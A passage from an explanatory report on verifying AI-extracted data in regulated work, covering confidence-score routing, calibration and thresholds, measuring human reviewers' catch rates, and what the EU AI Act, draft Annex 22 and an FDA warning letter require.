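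In the example, the tool flags some journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The team finds that the values are correct. It then considers whether the other journals with the same description are the unusual ones, and finds that someone had given them the wrong description. The transactions are genuine. If the tool hadn't given a reason for the flag, the team might have cleared the flagged journals and never looked at the rest. The FRC made up the example, so it illustrates how an explanation could help but isn't evidence of how often explanations do.

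A citation to the right clause may be enough to explain an extracted interest rate, because the auditor can read the clause. The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests that a tool could also show the chain of thought behind an output, with references to the information it considered. The FRC offers this as a way to stop auditors from misinterpreting the output, not as proof that the output is right.

### What US inspectors have reported

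The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms and publishes the results, doesn't appear to have published a finding specifically about AI extraction. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They’re Using Generative AI* reports that its staff have asked mostly larger firms how they use generative AI, as part of research into whether the standards need to change. The acting chair drew attention to the growing use of AI in a December 2025 speech, summarised in King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the AICPA Conference* (2025). The board got new leadership in February 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of comment letters have since urged it to put AI near the top of its agenda.

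The six largest firms had better results overall in the inspection reports published in August 2026. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 6 of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. In those audits, the firm hadn't obtained enough appropriate evidence for its opinion. The improvement may partly reflect gentler inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues there is reason to suspect pressure on inspectors to overlook problems at the largest firms.

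Inspectors did this work in 2025, before paragraph .10A applied to any audit. Auditors will finish the first calendar-year audits under the new rule in early 2027, so evidence of how well they test extracted data under it will not appear before then.

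## Using confidence scores to decide which values people check

The bank's model gets 2,000 of its 200,000 values wrong, and the bank has to correct at least 1,000 of them to meet its general limit. If staff reread every agreement, the model saves no work. The usual alternative is to check only the values most likely to be wrong. Software gives each value a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the value is to be right. Values that reach a chosen threshold go straight into the database, and the rest go to a person.

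Suppose the bank sends people the 15% of fields with the lowest scores, and these hold 80% of the errors.

| | Fields | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 30,000 | 1,600 | 5.3% |
| Accepted automatically | 170,000 | 400 | 0.24% |
| All | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% |

The accepted values have less than half the error rate that the general limit allows. If the bank had picked 15% of fields for review at random, 1,700 errors would have remained among the accepted values, and their error rate would still be 1%. About one in 19 of the values that reviewers see is wrong, though reviewers won't catch every error. Nobody reviews the values containing the other 400 errors, so the result depends on how well the score separates right values from wrong ones.

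### What draft Annex 22 asks for

In Section 9 of draft Annex 22, on AI in medicines manufacturing, PIC/S asks firms to log the model's confidence score for each result during testing, where applicable. It also asks them to set an appropriate threshold so that the model gives a result only when suitable. If the score is very low, the firm should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer.

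Drapeau describes these thresholds as forcing an undecided result, but the draft says only that firms should consider giving one. It doesn't specify a threshold or say what should happen to undecided cases. Pharmaceutical Online sensibly interprets the clause as a way to decide which cases a person checks. The logging requirement covers only testing, so a bank that borrows the idea should also log scores in daily use. Otherwise, it won't be able to show an auditor why nobody checked a particular interest rate.

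Drapeau also doubts that section 9 can work for language models, which the draft would bar from critical uses anyway. An "undecided" result is useful only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and a language model can assign a high probability to a false statement. The evidence supports this objection for scores that come from the model alone, but less so for scores that other software calculates from the page.

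### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the values are correct. About 90% of the values with a score of 90% should be correct. To check this, testers group values by score and compare each group with the reference standard, as in this invented example.

| Score | Share correct, calibrated system | Share correct, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 93% |
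| 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% | 64% |

If a bank accepted every value the second system scored at 99%, it would expect one error in 100 but get seven. PIC/S doesn't ask for calibration in section 9, so a firm could log scores and set a threshold without knowing how often values with those scores are right. ISPE, the pharmaceutical engineering society, suggested in its comments on the draft that generative models need other measures, including the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower Brier score is better.

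Calibration isn't enough for routing, however. If the bank's software gave every value a score of 99%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 99% of the values are right. Its Brier score would be 0.0099, very close to the ideal of zero. But the bank couldn't use the scores to decide which values to check, because they would all be the same.

The score also has to rank correct values above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The bank would normally need an AUROC of at least 0.83 to put 80% of the errors into the lowest-scoring 15% of fields.

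Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. *Beyond Logprobs* reports a system for invoices whose scores were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Refitting the scores to labelled examples cut that to 3.4 points and barely changed the ranking. Even 3.4 points is large compared with a 0.5% limit, so a bank with that limit should check calibration closely among the highest scores, where it will set its threshold.

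### Five sources of a score

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each one. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in a value and use the result as a confidence score. This score measures how predictable the text was, given everything the model had read, which may have little to do with whether the value is right. If OCR turned 2029 into 2023, the model can copy 2023 and give it a probability near 100%. Some vendors don't give customers the probabilities.

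A prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence, say from 0 to 100. These scores are often too high. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, describe a case in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a document's print time as its issue date, with a stated confidence of 94%. The scores can also be coarse. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 distinct scores across thousands of fields. When hundreds of fields share a score, a threshold has to accept or reject them all.

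The share of repeated runs that give the same answer can also serve as a score, but it misses any error that the model makes every time. If the model always overlooks the amendment on page 131, it will return the outdated maturity date in five runs out of five and get a perfect score. Five runs also cost five times as much as one and produce only a few different scores.

A second model may catch errors that the first one repeats, if the two don't make the same mistakes. Using a second model is the most promising check that needs only more model calls.

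Rule checks test whether line items add up to the total, whether a date is valid, or whether an account number has the right check digits. A failure is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which value. If net plus tax doesn't equal the gross amount, any of the three could have been extracted wrongly, or the supplier may have added up the invoice wrongly. A pass is much weaker evidence that the values are right. The outdated maturity date would pass, because it is a valid date after the signing date. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, rule checks added little, because the wrong values were in the right format and none of the fields had check digits.

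### How much agreement between two models is worth

Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, report that using two models raises extraction accuracy to 94% when both agree. The figure comes from *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, in which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus each extracted 23 items from publications about prostate cancer trials. In the final test, which covered 17 publications and 391 values, the models agreed on 342 values (87%), and 94% of those were correct. On the other 49, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%.

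Disagreement was therefore a very good reason to check a value, but about 20 of the 342 agreed values (6%) were also wrong, so agreement was a poor reason to skip checking. GPT-4-turbo made about 29 errors among the disputed values. A reviewer who read only those values would have seen about 60% of its errors, compared with the 80% assumed in the bank's example.

Shared errors explain the shortfall. Each model got roughly 12% of all values wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only five or six of the 391 values, and they would seldom have given the same wrong answer. Instead they agreed on about 20 wrong answers. Two models can fail together because they were trained on similar text, received the same bad OCR output or followed the same vague instruction. Most of the shared errors here seem to have been omissions, which is to be expected because two models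 that miss a value both leave the field empty, while two that misread a number can misread it differently. A bank should therefore trust two matching dates more than two matching answers of "not found".

The researchers also showed each model the other's answers for the 49 disputed values and asked it to reconsider. The models then agreed on 25 of them, and 76% of those answers were right. This is an improvement, but agreement reached this way is much weaker evidence than agreement between models that haven't seen each other's answers. A system should record whether the models agreed before or after seeing each other's answers.

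Both models are now old. Newer ones make fewer errors, but that doesn't show how many of the remaining errors two models share. The bank can measure this on its own labelled agreements by counting how often two models return the same wrong value. It can also make the models less alike, for example by giving one the OCR text and the other the page images.

### Combining the signals

Since each source misses different errors, recent systems combine them. Jin and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC built one for invoices and advertising order forms. It looks for each extracted value in the OCR text and measures how legible that part of the page is. It compares the value's position with where the same field appeared on similar documents. It also applies the rule checks and checks whether a second model returned the same value. A program trained on labelled examples combines these and other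 signals, 34 in all, into one probability.

The table compares the AUROC of the combined scores with that of simpler ones. The ranges cover three sets of documents and two models.

| Score | *Beyond Logprobs* | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Combined signals | 0.93 | 0.91 to over 0.99 |

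Both combined scores reach the 0.83 that the bank needs, but none of the simple scores do. The invoice test in *Beyond Logprobs* had only 267 fields, but a larger experiment by Jin and colleagues on 900 documents supports the same conclusion. In both experiments, evidence from outside the model accounted for much of the improvement. In *Beyond Logprobs*, OCR signals alone, such as how clearly the software could read the value, gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly better than a trained combination of token statistics.

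With better ranking, many more fields could be accepted automatically. When Jin and colleagues limited errors to 10% of accepted values, their system could accept 49% of fields on real invoices, 71% on advertising forms and 72% on synthetic invoices. Methods based on stated confidence or repeated runs could accept at most 7%. With a 5% error limit, the system could accept 28%, 41% and 68%, respectively.

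These limits are 10 to 20 times looser than the bank's, and the extraction was far less accurate. Only 52% to 64% of the values were correct, partly because the researchers used small models with reasoning switched off. Ranking may be harder when only 1% of values are wrong and the obvious errors are gone. The position signal also suits forms better than contracts, because an invoice number tends to appear in the same place on every invoice from one supplier, while a maturity date can be anywhere in a 137-page agreement.

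Contracts can use a different location signal, based on whether the value appears in the text and how many times. Gurram divides the strength of a match by the number of equally good matches, so a "2" that appears in eight places on a receipt gets an eighth of the credit of a value that appears once.

### Choosing the threshold

The bank can use a ranking in two ways. The first is to fix the amount of work, for instance by giving reviewers the 30,000 lowest-scoring values, and accept whatever error rate results. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), which presents a tool from the software company Cleanlab, suggests using scores this way to prioritise documents and fields. The second is to fix the error rate among accepted values and let the amount of work vary. An organisation with an acceptance criterion needs the second approach.

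To chothe threshold, the bank takes labelled agreements that it didn't use to build the score. At each possible threshold, it counts the values it would accept and the errors among them. It adds one to both counts, as though the next value were accepted and wrong, then divides the errors by the accepted values. It picks the lowest threshold at which the result is within the limit. Here is a hypothetical example with 5,000 labelled fields.

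| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | (Errors + 1) ÷ (accepted + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.10% |
| 95% | 3,500 | 6 | 0.20% |
| 90% | 4,250 | 10 | 0.26% |
| 80% | 4,700 | 24 | 0.53% |
| None | 5,000 | 50 | 1.02% |

With a limit of 0.5%, the bank would choose the 90% threshold from this list and send 15% of fields to people to check. If no threshold met the limit, it would send every field.

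This is a simple procedure related to conformal risk control, a family of methods that use labelled examples to keep a chosen kind of error below a limit. They don't require the score to be calibrated, or even good. With a bad score, the procedure sends nearly everything to people, so the bank saves little checking work but still keeps the error below the limit.

A confidence score can't make up for a bad extraction model, though. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that if the model's overall error rate is above the limit, a system can meet the limit only by withholding many answers. Even with a perfect score, the system could accept only the correct values, plus as many wrong ones as the limit allows. In Gurram's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 values from 800 receipts and got 49% right. With a 10% limit and a perfect score, the system could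 have accepted 54% of them (0.49 ÷ 0.9). The bank's model is right 99% of the time, so with a perfect score the bank could accept 99.5% of its values. It sends 15% to people because its score is imperfect.

The add-one rule also keeps the error rate below the limit only on average, over many possible sets of labelled documents. The bank has just one set, so its error rate could still exceed the limit. Gurram split the receipts at random 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the errors on the other. The table shows the results for four kinds of guarantee with a 10% limit.

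| Promise | Fields accepted | Errors among accepted | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Within it with 90% confidence, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, adjusted for clustered errors | 14.0% | 5.1% | None |
| The same confidence, counting whole documents | 6.0% | 2.0% | None |

The first row uses a better score than the others, so the stronger guarantee accounts for only part of the fall in acceptance. But a bank that relied on the first row's method would have had nearly a 50% chance of exceeding its limit. Only the last row's assumptions fit documents, and that method accepted nothing in almost half the splits. The third row looks like the best compromise for a bank with a few hundred labelled documents. A bank with a limit of 0.5% would need far more labelled documents than Gurram had for a limit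 of 10%.

Gurram also shows the effect of using the same labelled fields to build the score and to set the threshold. The system accepted 41.6% of fields, which made it seem much more efficient, but 12.7% of the accepted values were wrong, and it broke the limit in 95% of splits. A buyer should ask a supplier whether it used separate labelled fields for these two steps.

Mistakes in the labels matter too. Three people rechecked 149 values that a slightly simpler version of Gurram's system had accepted and found two wrong (1.3%), far below the 9.7% error rate calculated from the automatic labels for that version. Some correct values had been labeled as errors, but these made up about a fifth of the labeled errors on the receipts, too few to explain the whole gap. If labels are too strict, the bank reviews more values than it needs to, whereas labels that are too lenient would let it break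 its limit without noticing.

### Documents that differ from the labelled ones

All these methods assume that future documents resemble the labelled ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which roughly means that the labelled and future agreements could have arrived in any order. The assumption fails if the bank buys another lender's loans, starts scanning at a lower resolution or moves to a new model version.

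*Beyond Logprobs* tested its invoice system on shop receipts without retraining it. The AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.86, so the scores still ranked values usefully, but they were off by 24 percentage points on average. Refitting them to labelled receipts reduced the error to 2.5 points. Without that refitting, a 90% threshold set on invoices would have meant something quite different on receipts.

Changing the model has a similar effect. Gurram refitted one recipe to the output of two weaker models on receipts from the same collection. Errors stayed within the 10% limit on average, but the share of fields accepted fell from about 33% to 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for Qwen2.5-14B. A bank that switches to a cheaper model could spend more on reviewers' time than it saves on the model.

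The bank needs fresh labels to notice such changes. The review queue contains only low-scoring values, so staff also have to check a random sample of accepted values, including those with the highest scores, to find errors among them. Jin and colleagues expect to refresh their system with labels from the sample checks that financial institutions already carry out.

### The errors left in accepted values

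The 0.24% in the bank's example is an average over all fields. If the score works equally well on critical fields, 60 of the 400 remaining errors are in critical values, twice as many as the bank's limit allows. The bank could instead have people check every critical value, which would take the same amount of work.

| What people check | Values checked | Errors in accepted critical values | Errors in other accepted values |
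|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring 15% of all fields | 30,000 | 60 | 340 |
| Every critical field and nothing else | 30,000 | None accepted | 1,700 |
| Every critical field and the lowest-scoring 15% of the rest | 55,500 | None accepted | 340 |

The second option breaks the general limit, which allows 1,000 errors. The third can meet both limits, but people have to check nearly 28% of the values and find at least 270 of the 300 critical errors. A separate, higher threshold for critical fields might meet both limits with less checking, if the bank has enough labelled critical values to set one.

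The remaining errors are also unlikely to be random. They scored high because the text was legible, the values passed the rules and the models agreed, so many may share a cause. If 200 of the 400 were outdated maturity dates, about 2.4% of the 8,500 accepted maturity dates would be wrong, ten times the average. Raising the threshold would do little to catch errors that already score 99%. The bank should therefore have people check some values regardless of score, starting with the maturity date of every loan that has an amendment.

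## What human review must do and how many errors it leaves

If the bank sends its 30,000 lowest-scoring fields to human reviewers, those fields will contain 1,600 of the model's 2,000 errors, and the reviewers will miss some of them. Regulators have written rules about who should review AI output and what powers reviewers need. They haven't said what share of errors reviewers must catch, so the bank has to measure for itself how many its reviewers find.

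### The duties in the AI Act and draft Annex 22

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These could include the consumer lender's payslip software, but not the bank's model for company loans. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A loan officer would at least need to see the extracted income beside the payslip and be able to correct it before it is used in the credit score.

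The provider must also enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. This is a weak requirement, because reviewers who have been trained about the bias can still skim. The European Commission's *Article 26* probably has more practical effect. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who has 20 seconds per payslip and needs a manager's permission to change a figure arguably lacks both the authority and the support.

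Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lenders have no equivalent duty for extracted data.

Section 3.3 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22, on AI in medicines manufacturing, applies when a model gives input to a person's decision and the firm has reduced its testing of the model. Under the draft, the firm should include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under section 10.5, the firm should also keep records of the review. Someone may need to check every output according to a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

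Bhandari, writing for Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as testing the model less in exchange for monitoring the reviewer. In his experience, monitoring the reviewer is harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The exchange may also save less work than it seems to, because the bank needs values with known answers to show that its reviewers catch 75% of errors, just as it does to test the model.

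Checking every output doesn't catch every error. If people checked all 200,000 of the bank's values and caught 75% of the errors, 500 would remain. About 75 of those would be in critical fields, where the bank's limit is 30.

### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that hadn't reviewed its AI output. A trade article, *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, describes it as the agency's first warning letter relating to AI.

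The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA's rules. FDA treated the company's failure to review these documents for accuracy and compliance as a violation in itself. The company's quality unit, the staff responsible for approving such documents, had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the drugs were released. Inspectors then found that the company had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

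The company has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

This case concerned documents that AI generated, not data that AI extracted. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so AI wasn't its only problem and may not have been its worst. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney says the letter doesn't mean the agency is against AI. The letter also doesn't show that FDA expects every drug company to check every extracted field, and it sets no standard for how thorough a review must be.

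Two points do carry over to extraction. First, the people who must approve a record keep that duty whether a colleague or a model drafted it. Second, the company's most revealing mistake was an omission, and omissions are easy to miss for someone who reads only the AI's output. A reviewer could miss a guarantor left out of the bank's database in the same way.

### Calculating the remaining errors

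After review, a database contains three kinds of error: those that nobody reviewed, those that reviewers missed, and correct values that reviewers spoiled.

Remaining errors = U + (1 − c) × R + s × K

U is the number of errors in fields nobody reviewed, and R is the number in fields that people reviewed. The catch rate c is the share of R that reviewers correct. If a reviewer sees that 2029 is wrong but types 2013 instead of 2031, the error doesn't count as caught. K is the number of reviewed values that were already correct, and s is the share of K that reviewers change to something wrong.

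Suppose the bank's reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see and spoil nothing.

| Source of error | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Never reviewed | 400 errors in 170,000 accepted fields | 400 |
| Reviewed and missed | 25% of 1,600 | 400 |
| Spoiled by reviewers | 0% of 28,400 correct values | 0 |
| Total | | 800 |

That is 0.4% of all 200,000 fields, so the bank meets its general limit of 0.5%. It would still meet the limit with a catch rate as low as 62.5% if reviewers spoiled no correct values. But most values in the queue are correct, so even a low rate of spoiling can use up this margin. At a catch rate of 75%, spoiling 0.7% of the correct values would add about 200 errors and bring the total to the limit.

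Routing and reviewing matter equally in this calculation. The bank sends 80% of its errors to people, who correct 75% of them, so it removes 60% of all errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments. When people checked only the cases AI had flagged, raising the share of flagged errors they corrected from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the payment error target from 17 to 21. Raising the AI's detection rate by the same amount had exactly the same effect. The researchers assumed these rates, so the simulation isn't evidence of how well people actually review, but it suggests that an organisation could gain as much from better reviewers as from a better confidence score.

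The 0.4% figure doesn't show how many errors are in critical fields. All 800 remaining errors could be in borrowers' addresses, or hundreds could be in interest rates. If the confidence score and the reviewers work as well on critical fields as on the rest, 60 critical errors are never reviewed and reviewers miss 60 of the other 240. That leaves 120 errors, four times the limit of 30 for critical fields. If people check every critical value, 75 errors remain, which is still too many. To get down to 30, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors and change almost no correct values to wrong ones. Wrongly changing 0.1% of the correct critical values would use up the whole limit even if they caught every error.

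### Why reviewers miss errors

In the clearest experiment, trust in AI had a large effect on reviewers' accuracy, although the task involved images, not documents. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

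Rating a mammogram takes more judgement than reading a date, so a reviewer who has the right clause should do better than a mammogram reader. But the bank's reviewers will see about 18 correct values for every wrong one, which also builds trust in the extracted values.

Evidence from medical notes is closer to document checking, but it is mixed. *One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in this result, and some of the extra errors may be false alarms. By contrast, *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference may be partly because garbled speech often looks wrong on the page, whereas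 a language model's errors tend to be fluent.

Sources also disagree about how hard omissions are to spot. *For the record* warns that they may be particularly hard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The bank shouldn't assume that either is true of its own staff.

Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. People searching X-ray images of luggage, for example, tend to miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. Confidence routing helps because it concentrates errors in the review queue. Random checks of accepted values are much duller work, because only about one in 425 accepted values is wrong.

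Errors can also cluster in a few documents. *Who Fails Where?* found that the best model was 86% accurate on average but less than 65% accurate on a few ultrasound reports. The paper cautions that a reviewer used to occasional errors may overlook a report in which a third of the values are wrong.

Fatigue is a common complaint, though few people have measured its effect on checking extracted data. In *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) watched two research assistants copy data from ultrasound reports into spreadsheets. Some reports ran to 2,000 words, and opening each one took four or five steps. The assistants said their concentration fell during long sessions and they were more likely to make mistakes. Two people's impressions can't show how many errors fatigue causes, but they suggest simple improvements, such as opening the document at the right page.

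Time pressure presumably makes this worse. At one minute per field, the bank's queue takes 500 hours, and a manager who wants it done in half that time will get more skimming. The method of checking matters as well as the time spent. In *Visual Checking*, Erosa, Anderson and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 188 people to check data by eye, by reading it aloud or by entering it a second time. Double entry corrected more errors, even after they controlled for time spent.

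### Planting errors to measure reviewers

The bank can measure its catch rate by planting errors. Staff take values they have verified, change some of them, and put them all in the normal review queue. They count how many of the planted errors the reviewers correct and how many of the unchanged values the reviewers make wrong, then restore the right values before anyone uses the data.

If reviewers correct 75 of 100 planted errors, the binomial method used for testing the model gives a lower bound of about 67% on the catch rate, which is enough for the general limit. To show a catch rate above 90% for critical fields, the bank must plant at least 29 errors and reviewers must find them all. Showing that reviewers spoil fewer than 0.1% of correct values takes much longer, because they would have to check about 3,000 verified values without spoiling any.

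The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones. If staff plant misspelt names while the model returns outdated maturity dates, the measured catch rate will be too high. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) planted several kinds of error in data that people had extracted from research publications, and asked a language model to check it. The model noticed only one of ten wrong publication dates. When the researchers swapped two columns or two rows, it missed all 40 misplaced values and cited page numbers to support them. A test that used only invented values would not have exposed this weakness, because the swapped values were real but in the wrong place.

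A bank that uses a second model as a reviewer should also test it on missing values. Fox and colleagues removed facts from some clinical notes and added or altered facts in others, then had models compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. The models scored a note with an added or altered fact below the intact version 79% to 94% of the time. For notes with missing facts, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. An extraction schema already supplies part of that list, such as a field for the guarantor, but a reviewer can't tell from the schema that the model recorded only three of the four lenders named in an agreement.

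Section 3.3 of draft Annex 22 requires a firm to monitor its operators' consistent performance, and planting errors is one way to do that. The bank can also track how often each reviewer changes a value. With 53 errors expected in 1,000 fields and a catch rate of 75%, a reviewer should make about 40 corrections. A reviewer who makes five may have had a batch with few errors, or may be clicking "approve" without reading.

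Measuring people's work doesn't necessarily make them more careful. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (2008) examined whether checking and correcting a data manager's work reduced that person's later mistakes in a survey of 6,446 people with 730,194 data entries. It found no effect. If the catch rate is too low, the bank should therefore expect to change the review process, not just tell staff their scores.

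### Blind double extraction

A second reviewer will probably miss many of the same errors as the first, because both see the same plausible date on the same screen. If each reviewer caught 75% of errors and their misses were unrelated, about 19 of the 300 critical errors would remain. With overlapping misses, more would remain.

In blind double extraction, a person extracts the value from the document without seeing the model's answer, so a wrong answer can't influence them. Software compares the two values, and someone else settles any difference.

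The best evidence for this method comes from manual data entry. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets each, using single entry, double entry or visual checking. Visual checking left 30 times as many errors as double entry, according to *Unreliable numbers*, a later article on the design of number entry. The advantage is probably smaller for loan agreements, because two people reading a contract may both choose the same outdated date, whereas two people copying a number seldom make the same slip.

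Human error also creates a lot of extra work. Suppose people extract all 30,000 critical values blind and get 6.57% wrong, the average that Garza and colleagues calculated for record abstraction. They would make 1,971 errors, compared with the model's 300. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, person and model are both wrong on only about 20 values, and software flags the more than 2,200 values that only one of them got wrong. Someone then has to settle these disagreements and get no more than about ten wrong to stay within the limit of 30. Trained staff with precise field definitions should do better than the historical average, but the result still depends heavily on whoever settles the disagreements.

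The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. In a randomised trial of data extraction for systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier research, two people working independently took an average of 172 minutes per publication, compared with 107 minutes when one person extracted the data and another checked it. Checking may be good enough for many purposes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared human-only extraction with a method in which a model extracted the data and a person verified it, in six real systematic reviews. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per publication, and missed items were the most common error with both methods.

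Removing errors also doesn't always change the conclusions. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, in which double entry removed errors but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on how the researchers classified the drug's efficacy. A bank could therefore reasonably reserve blind extraction for critical fields, or just for its largest loans, where one wrong interest rate can matter by itself.

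### Concentrating review on fields that need interpretation

Another option is to give reviewers fewer fields and more time for each. Li and colleagues designed EndoExtract to do this for ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The research assistants they observed trusted numbers such as the size of the womb, but doubted descriptions that required clinical judgement. The system therefore requires a person to review only five interpretive fields, such as the type of endometriosis. It extracts more than 150 others automatically, and staff can check these if they wish. The review screen links each of the five values to a highlighted passage in the report.

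Four experts took part in a workshop on the system. Participants said the work felt like checking and correcting instead of entering data from scratch, and that highlighted passages made interpretive fields easier to judge. They also worried that the highlights could give false reassurance and encourage skimming. Li and colleagues didn't measure error rates with or without the system, so the workshop shows that the design is plausible but not that it leaves fewer errors.

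*Who Fails Where?*, by the same team, tested the model that EndoExtract uses on 49 reports with 185 fields each. At 86% accuracy, about 26 fields per report would be wrong. Even if reviewers corrected all five mandatory fields, at least 21 errors would remain in the average report. The exact-match scoring probably counted some harmless differences in wording as errors, but a research assistant who did the whole extraction by hand scored 98.4% under the same rules.

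Dividing fields into numbers and interpretation also leaves out most of the schema. Li and colleagues call the fields without mandatory review quantitative, but of the 185 fields in the *Who Fails Where?* schema, only six were numeric and two were dates. Another 157 were categorical, and the model was 77.3% accurate on those. If EndoExtract's schema is similar, most of the fields without mandatory review are of the type the model extracts least accurately.

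Concentrated review still makes sense if measured error rates decide which fields people see. The model often takes maturity dates from agreements that were later amended, but the bank's staff might trust these dates because they seem simple. Testing each field would reveal the errors. The bank could then have reviewers focus on amended maturity dates and complicated interest clauses, and accept currency codes automatically if the model almost never gets them wrong.

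## What explanation the rules ask for and whether reasoning traces provide it

A reviewer of the disputed loan may want to know why the model chose 2029. Regulators also ask for explanations, but they use the word to mean different things, and a supplier that advertises "explainable AI" may offer only one of them.

| Kind of explanation | For the disputed maturity date | Rule that asks for it |
|---|---|---|
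| How the system works in general | It reads long agreements in parts and sometimes misses amendments | AI Act, Article 13, for high-risk systems |
| Which input features mattered | The words "Maturity Date" beside the date raised its score most | Draft Annex 22, section 8; an option under SR 26-2 |
| Where the value is in the document | The highlighted sentence on page 12 | None of these three |
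| The model's own account of its reasoning | "The definition on page 12 gives the date as 30 June 2029" | None of these three |

All four explanations could be accurate and the date would still be wrong, because the amendment on page 131 replaced it. An explanation can help someone decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the value is right.

### What each rule asks for

In section 8 of draft Annex 22, on AI in medicines manufacturing, PIC/S asks firms to record which features of the test data contributed to a model's result. Where applicable, they should use a technique such as SHAP or LIME, or a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most. Before approving the test results, firms should review these features, in a depth that depends on the risk, to make sure they are relevant. For example, a heat map might show that a camera system that rejected every cracked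 vial in a test was reacting to a reflection that appears only in the photographs of cracked vials. The system might then miss cracked vials under different lighting.

Section 8 covers testing, so a firm wouldn't need a heat map for every vial in daily production. It is the most specific requirement for explanation in these rules, but it applies to the models that are easiest to explain and not to language models, which the draft keeps out of critical work.

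Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires general information about high-risk systems. The provider must make such a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. For example, a supplier of software that extracts data from payslips might have to tell lenders that the software confuses gross and net pay on photographed payslips.

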